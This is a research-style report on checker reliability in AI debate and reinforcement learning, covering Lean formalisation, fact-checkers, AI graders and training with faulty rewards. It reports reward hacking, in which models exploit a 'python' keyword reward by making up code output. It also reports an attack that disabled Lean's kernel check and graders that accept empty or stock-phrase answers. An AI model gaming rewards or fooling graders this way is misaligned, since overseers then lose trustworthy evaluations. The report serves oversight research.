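Arbiter even found bugs in two Olympiad programs that had scored full marks. One used zero to mean that no limit had been set, although zero was a legal limit, and a 14-byte input exposed the error. In the billing dispute, Bob's empty list exposes a bug in the same way, but only because Bob thought of it and the sandbox runs it correctly.

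### Proofs and simulations

In the proof checker Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. An error in the kernel is much less likely than an error in what people give it to check. As *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) emphasises, the kernel certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement means what its author intended.

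Suppose Alice claims that a customer's purchases minus refunds can never be negative. Somebody translates this into Lean and represents the amounts as natural numbers, which start at zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so the formal statement is true and the kernel accepts a one-line proof. The original claim is still false, because a customer can return more in a month than they bought that month.

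The same convention can turn a true claim into a false one. For every whole number n, (n − 1) + 1 equals n. With Lean's natural numbers this fails at zero, because 0 − 1 gives 0 and adding 1 gives 1. An honest debater with a good argument for the original claim still could not prove the formal version.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults, and a machine could certify 398 of them. These included statements with counterexamples, unsound axioms, and theorems that are vacuous, for instance because their assumptions contradict each other. Other statements left out a necessary assumption or simplified the problem. On corrected subsets, they found that such defects can raise or lower a model's score. The number of flags is not an error rate, since one problem can have several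 and not every flag is a real fault.

Having a model write the formal statement adds another source of error. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Of the answers it certified, 84.5% were correct, so roughly one in six was wrong despite having a valid proof.

The software around the kernel can fail too. Rajan's attacker passed one proof task by defining a custom proof command that switched off the kernel's type check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims, but debaters could still dispute the translation and the set-up of the checker.

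Gupta and Joshi's classification of checkers has no category for simulators. A general error rate for simulators would be hard to measure, because that requires comparing their predictions with real outcomes, which are often missing in the cases where people most need a simulator.

A tool can pass an audit without a single error and still be wrong in some cases. If the company's billing simulator matched the real bills of 300 randomly chosen customers, we could be 95% confident that its error rate on such customers was below about 1%, but we still wouldn't know whether it handles cases missing from the sample, such as empty lists.

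### Search tools and fact-checkers

A fact-checker that uses a search tool can fail to find the evidence or misread what it finds. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures using a record of every passage the system retrieved and every verdict it gave. The test used 293 claims with known labels, about two-thirds based on Wikipedia and the rest real claims from the web. A small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, judged whether the evidence on each claim was supporting, refuting, conflicting or insufficient.

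The system judged 215 of the 293 claims correctly when it searched small collections containing little besides the relevant evidence. When it searched the full collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia, it judged only 151 of them correctly. The table shows where the errors arose on claims for which annotators had recorded evidence.

| What happened | Errors with small collections | Errors with full collections |
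|---|---|---|
| The collection lacked some of the recorded evidence | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed some of it | 0 | 28 |
| The system found it but left some out of the judge's excerpts | 2 | 3 |
| A component failed | 4 | 2 |
| The judge had all of it and the verdict was still wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because, for the web claims, Pavlíček and colleagues could determine only whether the search in the full collections found the right pages, not whether it found the right passages.

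With the small collections, the system often answered "not enough information" when it had enough. It did so for 33 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, even though the judge had all the recorded evidence. The model itself abstained on 15 of them. On the other 18, the model gave a verdict, but the system's safeguards overturned it.

For example, one claim held that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a safeguard then changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another safeguard, meant to detect claims about what somebody had said, wrongly treated "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" as a verb.

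With the full collections, the model made the opposite error on Wikipedia claims. Annotators had marked 65 of these claims as impossible to settle. The model gave 49 of them the same label with the small collections but only 14 with the full ones, because it now found pages on the subject and usually labelled the claim supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of these verdicts were backed by good evidence.

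More searching did not solve the problem. The team tried several procedures that let the model search again, plan its questions or choose its own tools. With the small collections, these procedures took two to nine times as many calls to the model without a consistent gain. On 714 fresh Wikipedia claims, an agent that chose its own searches was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a single search. With the full collections, the simplest procedure, which asks the model whether it needs one more fact, gained one to four points in one run but not in another.

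In a debate, the debaters could do some of the searching, since Alice has a strong incentive to point the judge to a passage the tool missed. But she can do little if the judge has the passage and still draws the wrong conclusion. If the verdict is "not enough information", persuasion decides the leaf claim.

### AI graders

AI graders are usually more lenient than answer matchers. Gupta and Joshi cite a direct comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The matcher rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The AI grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. This gives a J of about 0.90 for the matcher and 0.50 for the grader. If an unchecked lie has an advantage of 0.2, as in the earlier model, honesty is the better strategy when the judge checks more than 18% of debates with the matcher, or more than 28% with the grader.

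Graders also lean towards acceptance when they score answers against a list of criteria. Measured against a panel of stronger models, a weak grader in a study of medical answers wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly denied 6.8%. For science answers, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. But a grader can also be too strict. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

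A grader may reject a correct answer because its input doesn't contain that answer. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven AI judges that check the values an AI agent passes to a tool, such as the ID of a rental car. On one benchmark, the judge's input included only the first 1,000 characters of each search result. Judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the text containing them was cut off than when it was visible.

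Missing information is only part of the explanation. On another benchmark, the judges could read everything, including the default value that applies when a user expresses no preference. They still accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the user's request.

Ma and colleagues also ran a controlled test on four of the judges, using lists with one correct entry and seven wrong ones and varying only the order. They measured how often a judge scored a correct value above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The judges did so 92–99.9% of the time when the correct entry was near the top, but only 40–49% of the time when it lay beyond the cut and a wrong entry remained visible. When the correct value was compared only with the visible wrong one, the figure was 27–40%. The judges had become what Rad and colleagues call anti-informative, because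 they systematically scored the wrong value higher.

This matters in any debate where the judge sees only excerpts. Suppose Alice's evidence is on line 4,000 of a server log and Bob quotes a misleading entry from line 20. A grader that reads only the beginning will probably side with Bob. Quoting the right line should help Alice, since three of the four judges recovered almost completely when they could read the full history. But when the team showed the judges snippets that contained a wrong value, three of the four each accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values. The judges followed whichever value the excerpts contained, so a debater who chooses or plants excerpts has some control over the verdict.

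Some graders can look for missing evidence themselves by running code or searching the web. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five such systems on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Most of these benchmarks test which answer people prefer, so they may not reward a grader for finding decisive evidence.

### Asking several graders, or the same one twice

Consulting more graders helps less when they make the same mistakes. As described earlier, the nine models in Kohli's experiment were worth only about two independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, as they did on 319 of 1,000 questions, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If they had erred independently, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

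The average model was wrong on about 32% of the questions, but with the correlation that Kohli measured, a typical model is wrong on about 59% of the questions that another model gets wrong. A dishonest debater who finds a claim that fools one grader therefore has a better than even chance of fooling the next one with it.

Choosing models from different developers barely reduced the overlap in their errors. The average correlation between errors was 0.39 for models from different developers and 0.44 for models from the same one. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Ambiguous questions don't fully explain the overlap, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 questions where at least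 80% of human annotators agreed.

More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, excluding one unstable method. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three sets of questions, while the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. Replacing a few of the models with people would probably help more than adding models.

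A grader can also give different verdicts on the same input, even with all deliberate randomness switched off. Pavlíček and colleagues ran their fact-checker twice on all 293 claims with identical settings and text, and the verdict changed on 20. With the full collections, it changed on 32 of 292 identical requests.

Overall accuracy hid most of this. In the first comparison, 11 verdicts changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but the number of correct verdicts in each of the three sets of claims changed by only one. A developer comparing average scores would think the checker was stable, even though a debater whose case depends on one claim could win one day and lose the next.

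Repeating the check immediately may not reveal the problem either. In another test, two consecutive runs gave identical replies for all 714 claims. The team suspected that data the server had stored from earlier requests affected the results, but did not establish the cause. If something like this is responsible, five checks in a row could all repeat the same mistake.

### Why a fixed sample can understate the error

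Most of these rates come from fixed sets of answers. The error rate that matters in a debate is the rate on the answers that the debate itself produces, and several findings suggest that it would be higher.

An audit can easily miss a rare flaw. Suppose one ordinary claim in 1,000 has a feature that always makes the checker pass it. An audit of 500 random claims has a 61% chance of including no such claim. An audit could also miss the off-by-one error in the answer matcher, because a sample of problems with small answers would never trigger it.

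AI graders can pass answers that contain almost nothing. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the entire answer was a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B passed these answers 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o passed them 14.6% of the time. Both models are now old. Testing the graders only on ordinary wrong answers would not have exposed this weakness.

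Developers can train a grader to reject the phrases they know about. In one study, this reduced the false accept rate for such answers to 0.1%. In another study, a new search found more phrases that the retrained graders accepted 9–31% of the time.

Errors can also become more common without a deliberate trick. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a grader that had no answer key. As the model producing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers the grader caught fell from 68% to 17%, presumably because stronger models make less obvious mistakes. The grader also rejected 49.0% of correct answers on hard problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. Debaters are likely to produce convincing mistakes and to dispute hard questions.

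The case is not conclusive. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how far fixed audits understate the exploitable errors that a model finds during training. An audit by attack can also overstate the danger in a debate, because the attacker works without an opponent. If Alice submits a patch that recognises only the 16 tested queries, Bob can propose a seventeenth. That query protects the judge only if the checker can run it and has the correct result for comparison.

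Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false accepts and false rejects separately, on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. They also want developers to deliberately attack AI graders. In a debate, this means auditing the fact-checker on the inputs the debaters actually give it, and repeating the audit as training changes the debaters.

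## Experiments: judges who can check a few claims

Even an accurate checker helps little if the judge asks it about the wrong claim or misreads its answer. Judges in the earliest experiments had few chances to make either mistake, because the debaters chose the evidence and the checker only compared text.

### Verified quotations

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave judges a question about a science-fiction story they could not read, along with one right answer and one wrong one. Two human debaters had the story, and each defended one answer. Most of the debaters in the study came from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software highlighted so the judge knew they were verbatim. Judges decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly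 lowered their score.

The judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where they questioned a single expert who had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. The average debate revealed 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters had, and judges rated its evidence worse.

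In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved AI debaters' results by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one a second model rated most persuasive. The table shows how often judges who had not read the story chose the right answer.

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
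| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy with verified quotations | 78% | 54% |
| Debate with verified quotations | 88% | 76% |

The checker in this experiment only looked for an exact match to a quotation in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation, and labelled the quotation as verified or unverified. To find out how much the checker contributed, Khan and colleagues also ran debates with arguments but no quotations, and debates with quotations but no arguments. AI judges did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone. The arguments therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one, even when the judge also had verified evidence.

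Even if a quotation matches its source exactly, it may not support the claim, and the debater may have left out something important. In the billing dispute, Bob could quote the part of the pandas release notes about version 0.21 and omit the part about 0.22. The tool would mark his quotation as verified, and the judge would depend on Alice to quote the rest.

Honest debaters often fail to present the best evidence. Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every debate that a human judge got wrong, and in 67% of them the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly. Often the story contained a passage that settled the question, but nobody quoted it. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46% of their judges' mistakes, although there were only about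 two dozen mistakes to examine.

A label is also useless if the judge ignores it. Khan and colleagues told their AI judges to trust only verified quotations, but the judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence, since without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to notice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes debates about little-known technologies, without a quotation tool. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting point was below 50% partly because the experimenters wanted about half the judges to begin with a false belief. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, a change that could be due to chance. The questions and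 judges differ too much from those in the quotation experiments for a comparison to show how much verified evidence helps.

### Letting the judge ask the questions

A pilot experiment in 2026 let the judge choose what to check. Its designer used an AI model to create three fictional worlds, each described in about a page, and 106 questions about them. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, read the relevant description and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates.

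The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It could not read the description, but it could ask a separate copy of the 70B model whether the description supported a particular claim. This checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
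| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few questions than with none. The designer then read the debates in which checking had turned a right verdict into a wrong one and found two main causes.

In about 60% of these debates, the 70B judge had asked about an honest claim that was true, or nearly true, and received a "no". In one, it asked whether a party called the Directorate had paid a penalty in iron without dispute. According to the description, the Directorate did pay, but the text did not mention whether anyone had disputed the penalty. The judge counted the "no" against the honest debater. If the question had left out "without dispute", the answer should have been "yes".

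The 8B judge mostly made a different mistake. In about 80% of its spoiled verdicts, it asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a correct "yes", and concluded that this debater had the better case. An engineer could make the same mistake in the billing dispute. Bob says Alice's change removes the special rule for customers without purchases. This is true, and Alice agrees, so confirming it doesn't show that the billing run will fail.

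The figures are weak evidence. The three debates on each question are not independent, so 318 debates contain less information than 318 separate questions would. The 70B judge's baseline of 1.9% is six lost debates, which could all come from two questions. The perfect score with 20 questions comes from only 39 debates. If the dishonest debater's true chance of winning were 7%, it would still lose 39 debates in a row about 6% of the time. The pilot therefore doesn't show that a large budget solves the problem.

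### Two bugs and a smaller effect

The pilot also had a more serious problem in its software. Maiorino reports in *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes* that he and the pilot's designer audited the code before repeating the experiment. They found that it had turned every "not addressed" into a "no" and garbled nearly every question sent to the checker, so nobody can tell whether the checker misjudged the iron payment or the software changed its answer. Maiorino and the designer withdrew their conclusions about why the checks had done harm. In his funding proposal on Manifund, Maiorino had written that the most likely failure was a similar one, in which the problems might come from the experiment's design rather than from debate.

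Part of the effect remained after the repairs. This table shows how much a small number of questions raised the judges' error rate in each round of work.

| Experiment | Questions allowed | Rise in error, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, with bugs | a few | 7.2 | 4.6 to 10.2 |
| Same debates, bugs fixed | a few | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.9 |
| New debates, four open models as judges | 2 | 3.9 | 2.2 to 5.7 |
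| Same new debates, two judges | 1 | 3.8 | 1.8 to 5.8 |
| New worlds, seven mostly stronger judges | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.1 |

The intermediate rounds also had flaws. In the repaired version of the pilot, each debater still knew the opponent's next argument, so Maiorino and his collaborator generated new debates for the next round. In that round, another bug always put the right answer to a given question in the same position. A correction they devised afterwards put the rise at about 4.6 points. When two judges went over these debates again, most of the harm came from Qwen3.8. Llama 3.3 70B's error rose by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

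Two further tests suggest that the checker's answers are not the only cause of the harm. Adding exchanges that contained no information raised error by 1.6 points, nearly half of the 3.4-point rise on the same debates. Maiorino also showed the questions and answers from earlier sessions to a judge starting afresh, in a neutral table, and this removed a large share of the harm. A judge may become attached to a line of questioning, or give too much weight to whatever it has just discussed. The evidence is weaker in the later debates, where the benefit of a neutral presentation was inconclusive when Maiorino counted only valid replies.

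In the final experiment, Maiorino and his collaborator tested whether recent models had the same problem. Without checks, their judges at first made too few mistakes for any harm to be measurable, and harder questions did not change that. The researchers therefore gave the wrong answer to the stronger debater, a departure from their original plan that they disclosed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 argued the honest side against Claude Fable 5.1. Seven judges considered 1,070 questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker.

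Without checks, the judges were wrong 4.34% of the time. Allowing one check raised this to 5.11%, and six of the seven judges did worse. With two checks the rise was too small to distinguish from zero, and with six the error rate was 4.29%, practically the same as with none. Claude Haiku 4.5, by far the weakest judge, was wrong on 21% of questions without checks and made roughly 70% of the errors in that condition. The other six judges were wrong on between 0.2% and 2.9% of questions.

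Even this small rise is uncertain. A filter was supposed to stop judges from asking the checker for the answer, but about one in ten of the questions it let through broke or may have broken that rule. If such questions changed the verdict in just one of every 400 sessions, the effect could disappear. Maiorino calls the result suggestive and concludes that the harm is small for strong judges.

The same experiment found a larger difference, unrelated to the budget. Judges who read only the description of the world were wrong 0.59% of the time, while those who also read the debate were wrong 2.41% of the time, about four times as often. Although these judges had all the evidence, a persuasive argument led some of them to ignore it. Asking six yes-or-no questions would be unlikely to protect them better than reading the full text did.

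### Why a good checker can make a judge worse

A checker can be fairly accurate and still lower the accuracy of a judge who trusts it too much. Suppose a judge is wrong in 2% of debates without help, and a checker is wrong on 10% of claims. If the judge follows the checker in half of the debates and its own view in the rest, it will be wrong in about 6% of them. A judge who is wrong in 20% of debates without help would reduce its error rate to 15% by following the same checker in half of them.

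The judge would do better to treat the checker's answer as one piece of evidence. Suppose the judge is 98% sure that Alice is right, then tests a claim that is true only if she is, and the check fails. With error rates of 10% in both directions, a failure is nine times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. This reduces the odds in Alice's favour from 49 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1, so the judge should still be 84% sure that she is right. Only a second failure, on a separate claim with independent errors, would justify changing the verdict.

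If the claim would be true whichever side is right, checking it should not change the judge's mind. A "yes" to Bob's statement about the special billing rule is correct but gives no evidence about who should win.

This calculation assumes that the judge knows the checker's error rates and its own, and that every debate is equally easy. A judge that is right 98% of the time may be close to guessing on the few debates where it most needs a check, and the checker's answer should count for more there. The judge has to recognise those debates to use its checks well.

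### Checking a critic or taking its word

A judge can also get help from a model that gives reasons instead of just "yes" or "no". Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposes a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the whole problem but has no tools, so it can check the critic only by reasoning, for example by working through a counterexample.

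Elasky and colleagues compared this with a set-up where the proposer explains its solution and there is no critic. They also read samples of the transcripts to see whether judges who reached the right verdict had worked anything out for themselves. The table combines those findings with accuracy figures from a reply to a reader in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

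| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in accuracy with a critic, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +10.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +10.8 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.6 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.3 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
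| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | +0.6 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the judges kept checking claims when a critic was present. The other two judges checked much less and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. When gpt-oss-20B saw only the critic's opening statement, it checked a claim in 16% of its correct verdicts.

Checking may not be what made the difference, however. In the three successful pairs, the critic was also better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two it was no better, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening to it. Because both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, these results can't show which matters more.

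The critic mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. With the three successful pairs, the false accept rate dropped by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the false reject rate barely changed. Nearly all of this benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals 94–99% of the time. A second model that only argued for another solution did not help in the same way, at least on the programming problems.

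In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems, which brought the total to eight combinations of model and subject, with gains on five. When the critic was wrong, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labels correctly, dropped from 88% to 47% for Qwen3.5-35B on code, from 90% to 56% for gpt-oss-20B, and from 78% to 52% for Qwen3-4B. Some of this drop is natural, because critics are wrong more often on hard problems, which are also hard for the judge. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges are mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

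Qwen3.5-35B did no better than chance when the critic was mistaken, even though the earlier transcript review found that it had worked through the problem in 98% of the correct verdicts examined. The review covered only correct verdicts, so the judge may have checked less in the cases it got wrong. It may also have worked through the problem while already leaning towards the critic's answer. A calculation in the transcript is therefore poor evidence that the judge reached its verdict independently.

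One reader, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that this was not really adversarial debate, because the critic could choose its side. He thought it was closer to a grader with extra steps. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial. The reader also worried that their main measure of performance favoured judges who gave a balanced mix of verdicts. The team recalculated the results with J, which does not reward balance for its own sake, and all five gains remained. The experiments support asking a capable, cooperative critic for a second opinion, but they do not show how a judge copes with a critic that has a reason to lie.

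Debate also fails to protect a judge when both sides are wrong. In an earlier post, from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had two GPT-5 debaters each propose a solution to a programming problem. When both solutions were wrong, the judge gave the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after two separate consultancies. They think that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. A check can reinforce this mistake. If a test shows that Alice's program fails, the judge may assume that Bob's works, but the judge needs to test that separately.

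### Which claim to check

A budget of one or two checks is worth having only if the judge finds a claim that separates the two answers. Suppose a judge is right in 90% of debates without checks. Testing a decisive claim raises this to 98%, while testing an irrelevant one misleads the judge in 5% of the debates it would otherwise have judged correctly. If five claims are open, only one of them is decisive, and the judge picks at random, the average change in accuracy is

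0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −2 percentage points.

With these invented numbers, checking helps only if the judge picks the decisive claim at least 36% of the time. The loss can occur even if the checker makes no errors.

Letting judges ask questions does not seem to make them better at finding the decisive point. Khan and colleagues let some human judges question the debaters between rounds to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. These judges were as accurate as those who only read the transcript. When an AI model asked the questions, AI judges did slightly worse. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a question online became more confident in an AI system's answer even when it was wrong. They may have searched for support for the answer rather than for a fact that could have disproved it.

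Judges also stop too soon. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other's opening statement. The scoring rule, which deducted points for every extra round, may have encouraged this, as any limit on how much a judge can check would.

In the cross-examination method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob searches for the decisive claim and a fixed rule determines how much the answer should count. In Maiorino's experiments, the judge had to do both.

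An engineer in the billing dispute could use the same arrangement. Bob picks the claim that `monthly_total` returns 0 for an empty list on the company's servers. He agrees to concede if it is true, and Alice agrees to concede if it is false. The engineer checks only that claim. If it also said that the bill prints normally, a "no" wouldn't show which part was false. A "not addressed" or a crash counts for neither side.

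Maiorino's tests with neutral tables give some support to separating the check from the conversation around it, but none of these experiments compared claims chosen by an opponent with claims chosen by the judge. Letting the opponent choose also allows a dishonest Bob to pick a true claim that the checker wrongly rejects. Letting Alice reply with a different test of the same claim would make this harder, provided the second test does not share the first one's errors, but it would use up another check.

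## Training experiments: models rewarded by a fallible checker

When a checker's verdict also serves as a training reward, the checker's mistakes spread, because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Most experiments on this effect use a single model that answers questions and an automatic checker that scores each answer, rather than a debate.

### How a reward changes a model

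Reinforcement learning from an automatic reward repeats four steps, which Rad and colleagues describe for programming tasks:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, such as eight programs.
2. The checker gives each program a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training software compares each reward with the group's average. If two of the eight programs pass, the average is 0.25. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.43, gives each passing program a score of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58.
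4. The software adjusts the model so that answers like those with positive scores become more likely and answers like the others less likely.

If one of the two passing programs is wrong, it still scores +1.73, because the software calculates scores from the rewards alone. If all eight pass or all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model does not change.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues use a simplified equation to work out how random errors affect this process. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. During training, p changes at the rate

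dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is again the margin by which correct answers are likelier to pass than wrong ones. Every other term is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. A small positive J only slows learning. At J = 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker.

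The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. The checker ran each program's tests and then changed some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 other problems on the first attempt. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs accepted (a) | Correct programs rejected (r) | Accuracy after training |
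|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The collapse at J = −0.1 may be larger than the planned error rates alone would cause, because programs over the length limit also received a reward of zero. The experiment ended too early to test whether a model trained with a noisy checker eventually catches up.

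The two checkers with J = 0.3 give different results because one passes far fewer programs early in training. It rejects most correct programs and all wrong ones, so σ is small and each pass gets a high score. If we assume the model solves each problem 12.8% of the time, the equation predicts that learning starts about 2.3 times as fast with this checker as with the one that accepts 70% of wrong programs. Rad and colleagues instead cite their result about late training as support, but that result favours the other checker, which never rejects a correct program, so the order might reverse in a longer run.

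Other experiments confirm that models can sometimes tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4, for which the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

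More training does not always make up the loss. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and in Rad and colleagues' analysis, training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J moves that point closer to the original model, so the gap remains however long training continues.

### A reward for the word "python"

The equation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich, drops this assumption. The team trained two open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, starting with a perfect checker and adding one kind of error at a time. Before training, the models answered about 21% and 16% correctly. The table shows their accuracy after training.

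| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any result within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
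| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the last checker, both models ended up far worse than they had started. They wrote Python code instead of just adding the word "python" to their usual calculations, and they made up the code's output because nothing ran it. With the "Certainly" checker, the models put that word in front of mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every answer passed, the rewards no longer differed and the models stopped improving.

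A developer would not have foreseen the collapse from J. The "python" checker never rejects a correct answer, so r is zero and J cannot fall below zero. Accuracy can still collapse. Suppose 5% of the model's first answers contain Python code and 2% of those are correct, while 21% of its other answers are correct. The checker then accepts only about 6% of wrong answers, and J is 0.94. But an answer with code always passes, whereas ordinary arithmetic passes 21% of the time, so training makes code more common. When every answer contains code, a is 100% and J is zero. All answers then earn the same reward, so training does not move the model back towards arithmetic.

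Egashira and colleagues tried to predict which errors cause a collapse. They trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. What mattered most was how often the model used the phrase before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Rewarding "reason step by", which was common and tended to appear in poor answers, left the model repeating its instructions, with an accuracy of about 2%. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in poor answers but was rarer, and accuracy still reached 89%. With phrases that tended to appear in good answers, such as "to the result", accuracy plateaued at around 70%.

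A checker with a lower overall error rate can lead to worse training. When the team let the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct result, it accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but training went worse, probably because the reward pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

False rejects did less damage, because the models could usually avoid them. When a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers. However, if a checker rejects every answer on some subject, a model cannot avoid the rejections and learns nothing about that subject.

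### When the model does not find the error

A checker can have a serious flaw that a model never encounters in training. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during the experiment's training, so it learned normally. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

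Whether models exploit a checker's error also depends on how often the exploit works. When "python" triggered a false accept only 80% of the time, accuracy did not collapse completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting the error. Correct arithmetic always passes, so models can come to favor it over a trick that sometimes fails.

Replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals had a similar effect. One perfect check every ten steps was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required one every two steps. In most of these runs, the model kept using the rewarded word or pattern and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

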